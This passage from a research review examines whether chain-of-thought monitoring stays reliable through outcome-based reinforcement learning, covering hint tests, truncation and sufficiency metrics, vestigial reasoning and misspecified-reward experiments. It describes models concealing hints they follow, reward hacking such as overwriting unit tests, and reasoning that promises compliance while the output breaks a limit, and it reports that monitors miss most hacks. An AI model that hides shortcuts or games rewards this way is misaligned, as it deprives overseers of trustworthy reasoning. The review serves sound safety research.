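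For the main tests, the researchers planted hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, code that appeared to come from the grader, or a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The researchers told a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, what the hint was and had it judge whether the hint had influenced the response.

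The score is a corrected version of the product given earlier for g-mean². For each problem, it is

g-mean² = min(D / R, 1) × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁),

where D is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags and R is the fraction owed to the hint, both as in the previous section. TNR₀ is the true negative rate on responses written without the hint, and TNR₁ is the rate on responses that saw the hint and did not follow it. The first factor is the upper bound described there. Wrong hints keep it from overstating detection by much on average, but with only four hinted responses per problem, the individual scores are coarse.

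### Gains before and after step 300

The next table gives the average gains for the two models on tests of science, code and general knowledge. It leaves out the maths tests, whose scores moved less closely with the others. The last column is a separate calculation of how many times each run had gone through its data by step 800, assuming the stated batch size of 128 refers to prompts.

| Training data | Gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 | Passes through the data |
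|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets | 0.15 | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 | 7.5 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 | 20 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 | 20 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 | 28 |

In every run, monitorability rose more in the first 300 steps than in the next 500. After that, the run trained on all four datasets gained another 0.09, the science run stayed level and the maths run declined. Some losses don't show in the averages. When Qwen3-4B trained on science alone, its monitorability fell slightly on the science tests and substantially on code. It also fell on a sandbagging test, which checks whether the model admits in its reasoning that it is giving wrong answers on purpose.

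Xiong and colleagues attribute the mixed run's late gain to its size and variety. The last column suggests that size alone may explain it. Runs that had repeated their data more often tended to gain less after step 300, with only maths and science out of order. By the end, the maths run had used each problem about 20 times, and the mixed run five or six times. A run on 18,600 different maths problems would help separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

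Early improvement is also common in RLVR generally. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters made around 80% of their final improvement in validation scores during the first pass through MATH, a collection of maths problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger set gained about as much in its first pass as in the next six. The early rise in monitorability may therefore reflect how quickly RLVR changes a model at the start.

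Accuracy is still a poor guide to monitorability. In most of the runs by Xiong and colleagues, accuracy kept improving throughout training, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and varied in sign across models and domains. The correlation was positive in maths and often negative elsewhere for the DeepSeek model, but negative in maths and positive in code for Qwen3-4B.

### A later stage can raise the score again

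Levelling off does not mean that the score has reached a ceiling. The researchers trained both models for 600 steps on everything except instruction following, then for another 600 steps on instruction following alone. These are the highest average scores that each kind of training reached:

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All four sets | 0.633 | 0.500 |
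| All except instruction following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All except instruction following, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

The extra stage raised the peak from 0.542 to 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the DeepSeek model. The comparison is not quite fair because the two-stage runs had 1,200 steps and the others had 800. Using the extra steps to train on more of the original mixture would have shown how much of the gain came from the new data. For Qwen3-4B, the two-stage run scored only 0.006 higher than the run on all four sets, so the order of the data may not have mattered.

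Training on instruction-following data alone gave the DeepSeek model the lowest peak of the four, and its accuracy on other tasks dropped substantially. Among models that had not trained on such data, those that followed instructions better were no more monitorable, and sometimes less so. Xiong and colleagues suggest that practice in satisfying explicit constraints is what helps.

### Longer responses and harder problems

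Two further experiments used only maths data and the DeepSeek model, with 400 steps of training. In one, the researchers varied the maximum response length allowed during training. The average monitorability score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. Accuracy was slightly better with the longer limits. Most of the decline in monitorability came from the code tests, where the score fell from 0.47 to 0.30, while the general knowledge score barely changed. The researchers suggest that a longer limit encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor.

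The other experiment varied problem difficulty. Easy problems had at least 8 correct solutions in 16 attempts, hard ones had between 1 and 8, and the medium set was a mixture.

| Training problems | Maths tests | Code tests | Science tests | General tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Medium | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hard | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

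More than half of the gap between the easy and hard averages comes from the maths tests, but training on the hard set gave the worst results on all four kinds of test. Xiong and colleagues think that hard problems give the model too few rewards to learn from. A group of responses that are all wrong gives GRPO no signal about correctness. If the model solves a problem once in 16 attempts on average, a group of 16 will contain no correct response (15/16)¹⁶ = 36% of the time. If it solves the problem four times in 16, this happens only 1% of the time. So a lack of reward would explain the result only for the very hardest problems, unless the model did worse in training than the difficulty labels implied. It may have done worse because the labels came from statistics published with the problem set, and the 4,096-token limit could have cut off long solutions.

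Monitorability scores also depend on the difficulty of the test. They fell as logic puzzles became larger, and they were lower on GPQA than on an easier set of science questions. As a model gets better at a subject, the same test becomes easier for it, and its score may rise for that reason alone.

These experiments changed the length or difficulty from the first step of a run, so they do not show what happens when a developer trains on easy problems until the score levels off and then moves to hard ones. That would be a natural way to train an improving model.

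### Why would an unrewarded property improve?

Xiong and colleagues looked for internal changes that accompanied higher scores. The first was lower entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. If pₖ is the probability that the model gives to token k, the entropy at that point is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. The researchers averaged the entropy over each response. Checkpoints with lower entropy were usually more monitorable, and the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82 for the DeepSeek model on MedQA, a set of medical questions. They interpret this to mean that RLVR narrows the model down to a few habitual ways of reasoning, which are easier for a monitor to read.

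The correlation between entropy and monitorability does not establish that one affects the other. Many of the checkpoints come from the same runs. RLVR typically lowers entropy, and monitorability rose in most of these runs, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A better test would keep entropy from falling during training and check whether monitorability still improved.

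The second change was in attention, the mechanism that weights how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces a new one. The researchers added up the weights between the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. As monitorability rose, attention from both the reasoning and the answer to the prompt tended to increase. But attention from the answer to the reasoning was negatively correlated with monitorability. If training had improved the score by making the model use its reasoning more, one would expect a positive correlation.

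Some of this may be arithmetic, because each token's attention weights add up to one, so more attention to the prompt tends to leave less for the reasoning. A shorter chain of thought also has fewer tokens to attend to, so the total attention it receives could fall even if the model used it in the same way as before.

### Does the score reward dependence on the prompt?

Xiong and colleagues themselves worry that a model may score well on a hint-based test by attending closely to the prompt, where the hints are, whether or not its reasoning leads to its answer. They warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the reasoning looks faithful but only rationalises an answer that came from the prompt.

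Under the monitor's instructions, a response should explicitly mention the hint, and it counts as influence if the model brings up the hint and then tries to check or justify it. A model that learned to go through everything in the prompt would mention more hints. Instruction-following tasks seem likely to teach this habit, because the model has to find and obey every constraint. The true negative rates only partly guard against counting this habit as faithfulness. They fall when the monitor flags a response that mentions the hint and rejects it, but not when it credits a mention that had nothing to do with the answer.

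The published scores are best read as a measure of how openly the model mentions the hints it follows. The formula counts a response as influenced whenever its answer matches the hint, so a rule that flagged every matching answer without using the reasoning would score close to 1. The published scores are far lower because the monitor looked for an admission in the text.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats an answer's direct dependence on the prompt as a sign of unfaithfulness, on the view that information from the prompt should reach the answer through the reasoning. One of its measures uses gradients, which describe how much a small change to each token would affect the answer, to estimate the share of the answer's sensitivity that lies with the prompt tokens. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the answers that a hint had changed, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B,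 and its answers were less sensitive to the prompt. This runs against the attention result, but both findings could be true because attention weights and gradients measure different things, and a comparison of two models need not match a comparison of checkpoints.

Xiong and colleagues used a test that leaves the prompt unchanged to check whether their score reflected more than dependence on the prompt. They changed the conclusion at the end of a reasoning draft and checked whether the model's final answer followed the change. They also checked whether the model gave the same answer when it had to respond immediately as when it could explain further first. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that did well on the hint tests usually did well on this draft-to-answer test too. For the DeepSeek model, results from the two kinds of test agreed in maths but much less consistently on general questions.

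This reply is reasonable for Qwen3-4B but incomplete for the DeepSeek model. Many of the drafts came from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, so the test shows how a checkpoint treats reasoning it did not write. An answer that follows an altered conclusion also shows only that the model read the last step. It does not show whether training changes the causal importance of the reasoning as a whole, and the researchers say the metrics need further investigation.

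### How much of the early gain is luck?

The early gains have another problem, which lies in how the researchers chose the checkpoints. The figure for steps 0–300 is the largest improvement over the starting model at any checkpoint in that phase. The highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose that the true score stays constant over six checkpoints, and that each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of six draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be too high by about

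1.27 × 0.03 ≈ 0.04.

The six checkpoints and the error of 0.03 are assumptions for this example. The study's text does not state how often the researchers scored their models or how large the error was.

How much luck distorts the late gain depends on how the gain was calculated. The paper describes it as the additional gain relative to the peak of the early phase, and the appendix gives no formula. If it is the best late score minus the best early score, luck inflates both scores, and with ten late checkpoints the gain would be too high by only about 0.01. If it is the final score minus the best early score, the gain would be too low by about 0.04. The next table adjusts the published gains under each reading.

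| Training data | Early gain, adjusted | Late gain if it uses the best late score | Late gain if it uses the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| All except instruction following | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Code | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Maths | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Science | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

If the late figure uses the best late score, the published pattern holds and the decline in maths is slightly worse than reported. If it uses the final score, four of the six runs gained more after step 300 than before it, although the late phase was 200 steps longer, and the maths run levelled off rather than declined. Either way, most of the early gain from science is lost.

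The adjustment is probably too large, because when a score is still climbing, the best checkpoint tends to be the latest one and luck matters less. Averaging several tests before picking the best checkpoint would also reduce the error. But the calculation shows that the contrast between early and late gains could depend heavily on a detail the study doesn't specify. Reporting scores at steps 0, 300 and 800, chosen in advance, would remove the problem. Fu and colleagues avoided it by picking the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation examples separate from their final test. In the runs they report, this was always the last checkpoint.

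Random variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trained models that can choose not to act, repeated one accuracy-based objective with three random seeds. The results differed more between seeds than between reward objectives. Xiong and colleagues report no repeated runs. A difference of 0.15 between training sets may well be real, but one of 0.01 or 0.02 means little.

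The choice of monitor seems to matter less for most of the tasks. Scores from a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, correlated with the original monitor's at 0.88 to 0.98 on four of the five tasks. On code, the correlation was only 0.62, so the trends there are less certain.

### Runs that did not level off

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* found that hint acknowledgement declined under ordinary outcome-based training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 maths problems without hints, then tested successive checkpoints on 1,000 validation problems with wrong hints added. Among the responses that followed a hint, the share that acknowledged it fell as training went on. This agrees with the late maths result in the other study, which used a smaller model with a different starting point. Part of the decline could come from the hints working on different questions as training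 progressed.

A different measure points the other way. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had a second model predict how the first would answer a related question, with and without seeing the first model's explanation. They define

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. The researchers applied the measure to checkpoints of OLMo-3 and concluded that faithfulness may increase throughout post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. In Dhoot's hint test on the same model family, the concealment rate hardly changed during RLVR.

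The two results need not conflict, because an explanation can help someone predict the model's ordinary behaviour without revealing that the model took a hint. The main results of Mayne and colleagues also concern explanations given to users, although they reached the same overall conclusion with chains of thought. RLVR may also have increased the measured gain by making answers more consistent. A model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict however good its explanations are, and for Qwen3-32B, this inconsistency alone capped the possible gain at 77.8%. More consistent answers would raise that cap.

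Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a more limited benefit in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. He gave addition problems to checkpoints taken after SFT, DPO and RLVR, and had each one answer using reasoning written by the others. All three were more accurate when the reasoning came from the RLVR checkpoint. That checkpoint had learned to write more useful reasoning, at least on the problems it finished, but it often failed to stop on six-digit sums. The experiment did not test whether the reasoning would disclose a hint.

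In RLVR, the score therefore often rises early and then changes more slowly, but it does not settle at a stable level. The training data affects how high the score goes and how it changes afterward. In Xiong and colleagues' study, a score from step 300 would have understated the later monitorability of the models trained on all four sets. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an early score would have overstated how often the later model reported following a hint, even though its training data contained no hints and its reward depended only on the answers.

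## Does the answer still depend on the reasoning after training?

A rising score on a hint test means that the model mentions more of the hints it follows. The test doesn't measure whether the model still needs its reasoning to reach an answer, which training can also change. After training on thousands of similar puzzles, a model may be able to produce the answer immediately and still write a chain of thought that no longer affects the answer.

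In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer's dependence on the reasoning through RLVR in two ways. They cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer changed, and they gave the reasoning to a second model to see whether it was enough to determine the answer.

### Causal Importance of Reasoning

The first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a finer version of the truncation test that Lanham and colleagues used. Suppose the reasoning has T tokens and the model ended with the answer y. The researchers keep only the first k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to y. They then compare pₖ with p_T, the probability after the full text, and average the differences over all the cuts:

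CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Each distribution here has just two outcomes, y and anything else. If m is the average of p and q, then

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m),

where KL(p, m) = p log(p/m) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − m)).

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. Here are two invented chains of thought of four tokens each:

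| | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | All 4 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer emerges late: probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | |
| Divergence from 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Answer known from the start: probability | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| Divergence from 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

A score near zero could mean that the model had in effect decided before it began to write, as Yu and colleagues interpret it, or that the decisive step came early in a long text. Suppose the probability is 0.10 through the first tenth of the text and 0.90 afterwards. CIR would then be only 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.05, even though the model needed that first tenth. Reporting the probability with no reasoning, which the formula leaves out, would distinguish the two cases.

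A high CIR score is also ambiguous. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a wrong answer after truncation shows only that the model could not finish the remaining work from where the text stopped. When they tested Qwen3-32B on problems from the 2024 AIME, accuracy was 13% with a quarter of the reasoning and 60% with three quarters. The retained text already contained the correct answer in 16% and 68% of cases, respectively. On hard problems, CIR may therefore largely reflect how late the answer first appears in the text.

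### Sufficiency of Reasoning

For the second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), the researchers delete the model's answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A verifier, GPT-4o mini, then tries to find the answer twice, once from the question and the reasoning together and once from the reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the question is to solve 91a + 101 = 2103. If the reasoning contains the equation 91a = 2002, reached by subtracting 101, and an instruction to divide by 91, the verifier can reach 22 without the question, so SR is 1. If it contains only instructions to move the constant and divide by the coefficient, the verifier can reach 22 only with the question, so SR is 0. If seven out of ten chains of thought have an SR of 1, the average is 0.7.

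Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test, since a chain of thought can pass with steps missing. A chain of thought would also be more likely to pass if it copied the question. Applied literally, the formula gives a score of 1 when the verifier finds no answer either time. The choice of verifier seems to matter little, as scores from GPT-4.1 mini correlated with the original scores at 0.97.

### Results on forty puzzle tasks

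The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions but not trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles, favouring those the model could already solve some of the time. They used GRPO with 20,000 examples per task, or about 156 updates if each example appeared once.

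| | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the score fell | 19 | 17 |
| Correlation between starting and final scores | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between change in score and change in accuracy | 0.17 | 0.57 |

Roughly half of the scores fell, so the experiment shows neither a reliable improvement nor a general decline. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1.

The correlations between starting and final scores help show how long an early measurement remains useful. Tasks that started with relatively high sufficiency tended to keep it, and the same was true to a lesser extent of causal importance. But these are rank correlations, which compare the order of the tasks and don't measure whether scores rose or fell overall. If every score halved, the correlation would be 1 because the order would not change.

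Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. The 50-point figure describes these tasks and shouldn't be taken as a general threshold. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

The reasoning text changed differently across tasks. On geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and the final intersection. On matrix puzzles, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a list of operations with no intermediate matrices. In its reasoning on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between cells, the trained model might write only that the player needs to find the correct number for each cell.

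Three other models also failed to show consistent gains. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, and its changes in accuracy correlated with changes in CIR at 0.59 and in SR at 0.45. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance, so the link between better performance and better reasoning varies even within one model family.

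### Training the model to answer directly

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn many of these puzzles without reasoning, so they repeated the training with a prompt telling it to answer immediately and left the other settings unchanged. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 5.3 points less accurate than those trained to answer directly, but on the remaining tasks they were 18 points more accurate.

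The direct-answer runs show that models could learn the low-scoring tasks without a chain of thought. Because those runs used different models from the reasoning runs, the evidence that the reasoning models' answers did not depend on their chains of thought comes from the low CIR scores.

Reasoning could still have helped. On eight of the low-scoring tasks, the researchers first trained the model on a stronger model's reasoning and then applied RLVR. With enough examples, final accuracy was between 50% and 63%, compared with about 30% without this first step. The original model may have learned to do without reasoning because it had no useful reasoning to start from.

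*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar case. Its models read several candidate solutions to a problem and produced a final answer. Their reasoning quickly became shorter during reinforcement learning, until they often just copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from the instructions. A version trained without reasoning was only slightly less accurate. Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing the same placeholder on futoshiki puzzles in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

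### The vestigial reasoning hypothesis

The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests why a model can keep writing out reasoning it no longer needs. At first, responses that include the decisive step are more often correct, so training makes that step more common. Meanwhile, the model may learn to take the same step within a single forward pass, which is one run through the network to produce one token. Once it can do this equally well, writing the step out brings no extra reward.

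Suppose a share q of responses write out the step, with accuracy a₁, and the rest leave it out, with accuracy a₀. The average reward is

q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀,

and it rises with q at the rate a₁ − a₀. If the accuracies are 80% and 50%, there is a clear advantage to writing the step. If both have reached 98%, the advantage is zero, and so is any advantage to leaving the step out. The text can then survive like a vestigial organ.

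The post applies this to an experiment by Arditi and colleagues, in which a model approves or rejects loan applications and earns reward for following a secret rule. Reasoning that mentions income will usually lead to the rewarded decision if the rule is to approve applicants with positive net income, but to the wrong decision if the rule is to approve those with negative net income. In the second case, training favours text that ignores or downplays income, even though income determines the reward.

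Arditi also tested whether a trained loan model still needed its reasoning. The model followed its secret rule in 99.5% of cases when it reasoned first. When it had to answer immediately, it followed the rule in 73.6% of cases with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Arditi concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion is rather generous. If approvals and rejections were equally common, guessing would be right half the time, and the model kept only 48% of its advantage over guessing with the original instructions and 63% with the others.

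### What the hypothesis predicts about a plateau

According to the post, this process may explain why outcome-based training only briefly increases how often the model admits to using hints. Admissions should rise as long as writing about the hint makes the rewarded answer more likely, and stop rising when the model does equally well without mentioning it. The level they reach depends on how quickly the model learns each way of reaching the answer. If the starting model often writes the decisive step, that habit can spread before the model learns to do equally well without writing it. Once neither way has an advantage, the share of responses using each should stay roughly the same.

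In many hint tests, a₀ may be high from the beginning, because a model needs no intermediate steps to copy a suggested answer, such as one from a professor. a₀ should start lower on a puzzle that requires a long derivation.

The direct-answer results fit this account well, and the loan experiment fits it in part. The shrinking text fits less well, because if unneeded reasoning had no effect on the reward, there would be no reason for it to shrink to a placeholder. Perhaps the text shrinks because longer text gives the model more chances to make mistakes, so short responses earn slightly more reward. The 5.3-point disadvantage of the reasoning models on low-scoring tasks is consistent with this.

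To test the explanation for the plateau, researchers would need to measure accuracy with reasoning, accuracy without it, and how often the reasoning mentions the decisive factor at every checkpoint. If mentions stopped rising while the model still lost a lot of accuracy without its reasoning, something else would have to explain the plateau. Mentions that kept rising long after that loss had disappeared would also count against the explanation. A model that has always reasoned may do badly without reasoning simply because it has had no practice at answering immediately, so researchers should give a copy of each checkpoint some of that practice before measuring its accuracy without reasoning.

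The post's author says parts of it may be significantly wrong. When a commenter suggested that a length penalty would remove most vestigial text, the author agreed that it probably would.

### Some tasks need the written steps

He and colleagues show that on some tasks a model needs the reasoning no matter how much it is trained. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. Each token the model writes and then reads back allows another pass.

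In their clearest example, a model is given a series of rearrangements of five objects, each from a set of 60, and must name the combined result. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer can do noticeably better than guessing on long enough series if filler replaces its reasoning. Small transformers that had learned to write out each intermediate result solved the task at every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements. With the reasoning erased, their accuracy was between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Models that went through reinforcement learning on the final answer also dropped to the guessing rate when their reasoning was erased, from between 71% and 80%.

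"Long enough" depends on the model. Without written steps, a two-layer network could follow about 8 rearrangements, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. Large language models have many more layers, so a problem that takes a person many steps may still fit into one pass. On the vestigial reasoning post, the author's reply to a question about long proofs suggests that a model might do five steps in each pass and still write out all twenty.

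He and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They then replaced the reasoning with filler on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Model | Training step | With reasoning | With filler | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 89.1% | 25.8% | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 95.3% | 29.7% | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 425 | 57.3% | 20.5% | 36.8 |
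| Qwen3-8B | 45 | 85.3% | 26.6% | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 255 | 78.2% | 18.8% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 110 | 87.4% | 31.6% | 55.8 |

Accuracy with filler was lower at the later checkpoint for both the 4B and the 8B model. It should have risen towards accuracy with reasoning if the answers were coming to depend less on the reasoning. The gap between the two accuracies is smaller for Qwen3-4B at step 425 because its accuracy with reasoning fell sharply. The first two rows are less certain because they cover only 64 problems.

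Larger Qwen3 models also fell to roughly the guessing rate when filler replaced their reasoning on versions of the rearrangement task that a single pass could in principle solve. The researchers had expected almost no loss there. The filler test therefore shows that these models still used their written reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the problems require it. A different kind of training might teach the models to manage without it.

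### Why monitorability can rise anyway

Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose early in most of their runs, while Yu and colleagues found no dependable gain in either of their scores. Part of the difference may come from the experimental setups. Unlike Xiong and colleagues, Yu and colleagues started with models that had no earlier training in reasoning. They also limited the reasoning to 1,024 tokens and used puzzles that often did not need it.

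The scores also measure different things. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes between reasoning tokens, which help the model produce its answer, and reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading those tokens as English. The two need not match. Suppose a model follows a professor's hint and answers B:

| What the model writes | Would deleting it change the answer? | Does it reveal the hint? |
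|---|---|---|
| A remark that the professor favours B, when B was already settled | No | Yes |
| An argument for B that leads to the answer but omits the professor | Yes | No |
| A promise to consider every option carefully | No | No |
| A derivation of B that starts from the professor's opinion | Yes | Yes |

If training replaces empty promises with remarks about the professor, a monitor will catch more cases while CIR stays near zero. Similarly, sufficiency (SR) generally rose during training in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, although CIR stayed close to zero on some tasks. The attention results of Xiong and colleagues also fit this pattern.

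However, later training may remove a remark that had no effect on the answer, because omitting it lowers neither accuracy nor reward. Training is more likely to keep steps that the model needs, because responses without them are more often wrong. But the proofs by He and colleagues hold whether or not a person can read the text, so a model could keep using its reasoning while the wording became less informative to a monitor.

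## What happens when the reward favours something the prompt does not ask for?

In most of the experiments so far, the reward favoured what the prompt asked for, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. Developers can't always arrange this. A developer who wants correct code may have to reward code that passes a set of tests, and a faulty program can pass if the tests are incomplete. A reward that favours something other than the intended result is called misspecified.

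*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which measures success at the intended task and is often unavailable, from the proxy reward that training uses. A flawed checker can make reward hacking possible, as can a question with so few possible answers that a shortcut often gives the right one. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models on coding tasks have overwritten unit tests or ended a program early to get a passing score. Reward hacking is implicit when a plausible chain of thought conceals the shortcut.

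### Why the reasoning can keep to the stated task

Let V(c) be the average reward of the outputs that follow a chain of thought c, and V̄ the average over all the chains of thought that the model writes for the same prompt. When only the output earns reward, GRPO (leaving aside its division by σ) makes c more or less likely in proportion to

V(c) − V̄.

Nothing in this requires the text to mention what the reward favours. Suppose the prompt sets a limit of 900 words, but only answers longer than 900 words earn reward. These starting figures are invented:

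| Reasoning | Share of responses | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plans openly to exceed the limit | 0.01% | 100% |
| Promises to keep to the limit, then lists twenty topics to cover | 20% | 40% |
| Promises to keep to the limit, then lists three topics | 79.99% | 5% |

The average V̄ is 0.12. The open plan has the highest V(c), but with eight responses per prompt, the model would write it for fewer than one prompt in a thousand. The list of twenty topics is common enough for training to start reinforcing it immediately. Training also directly makes long answers more likely, whatever reasoning comes before them. Once nearly every answer exceeds the limit, V(c) is close to 1 for all three kinds of text, and training no longer favours any of them. Even though training has never penalised an honest plan, the model may then promise to be brief and write 2,000 words.

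### Three tasks with paired rewards

Yan and Hewitt designed an experiment in which a program could label every hack. They trained two copies of each model from the same starting point and on the same prompts, one with the true reward as a control and the other with a misspecified reward.

| Task | True reward | Misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit |
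| Compare two answers fairly, one from Gemini and one from Claude | A score close to 50:50 | A score close to 90:10 in Gemini's favour |
| Write code that passes all tests | Passing all ten tests | Passing at least one test and failing at least one |

Each model had its own word limit, between 909 and 1,472 words, which 90% of its earlier answers did not exceed, so hacks were rare at the start. In the judging task, human annotators had liked both answers equally, and the prompt named the model family behind each one. A score counted as a hack if it gave Gemini more than 70%, which made it closer to 90:10 than to 50:50. The coding task used medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site.

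These rewards exaggerate flaws that occur in real training, such as a preference for long answers. The coding reward is the least realistic. Incomplete tests normally reward correct programs as well as some faulty ones, but this reward gave nothing to a program that passed every test. It therefore put much more pressure on the model to write bad code than incomplete tests normally would.

The monitor read the prompt, the stated aim and the reasoning, but not the output. A developer who had the output could check for a hack by counting the words. The experiment uses these easily checked hacks as stand-ins for ones that a developer could not check, to test whether the reasoning alone would reveal them.

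### Which hacks did the reward cause?

The control copy also produces some faulty programs, so the misspecified reward did not cause every hack. Yan and Hewitt use the same corrected g-mean² as Xiong and colleagues, but p₁ is the hack rate under the misspecified reward and p₀ is the hack rate in the control.

For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of GPT-OSS 120B, the hack rates on coding were 0.67 and 0.15, so the fraction of hacks attributable to the reward, R, is (0.67 − 0.15) / 0.67 = 0.78. A monitor that flagged 20% of the hacks would have a corrected true positive rate of 0.20 / 0.78 = 0.26. If it had no false positives, its g-mean² would also be 0.26.

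As before, the corrected rate is an upper bound. In the example, all the flags could have been in the other 22%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.26. The length and judging tasks don't have this uncertainty, because the controls never hacked and R is 1.

Yan and Hewitt call this score intervention g-mean². They also report a reward-intent g-mean², which measures whether the monitor can identify which reward a model was trained on. If a model trained on the misspecified reward happens to write an acceptable answer, flagging its reasoning lowers the intervention score but raises the reward-intent score.

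### How much the monitors caught

The experiments ran gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on all three tasks, with three random seeds each. The main monitor was GPT-5.6 Luna, and GPT-4.1 mini was a weaker one. The figures after ± show the spread across seeds.

| Task | Model | Hack rate | Intervention g-mean² | Reward-intent g-mean² | Intervention g-mean², weaker monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
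| Length | gpt-oss-20b | 1.00 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 1.00 | 0.23 ± 0.17 | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Length | Nemotron | 1.00 | 0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Judging | gpt-oss-20b | 1.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Judging | gpt-oss-120b | 1.00 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Judging | Nemotron | 0.93 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.00 |
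| Coding | gpt-oss-20b | 0.67 | 0.27 ± 0.27 | 0.26 ± 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Coding | gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.20 ± 0.16 | 0.24 ± 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Coding | Nemotron | 0.59 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The average hack rate was 0.87 under the misspecified rewards and 0.05 in the controls. The main monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average, and the hacks it missed account for most of the low scores.

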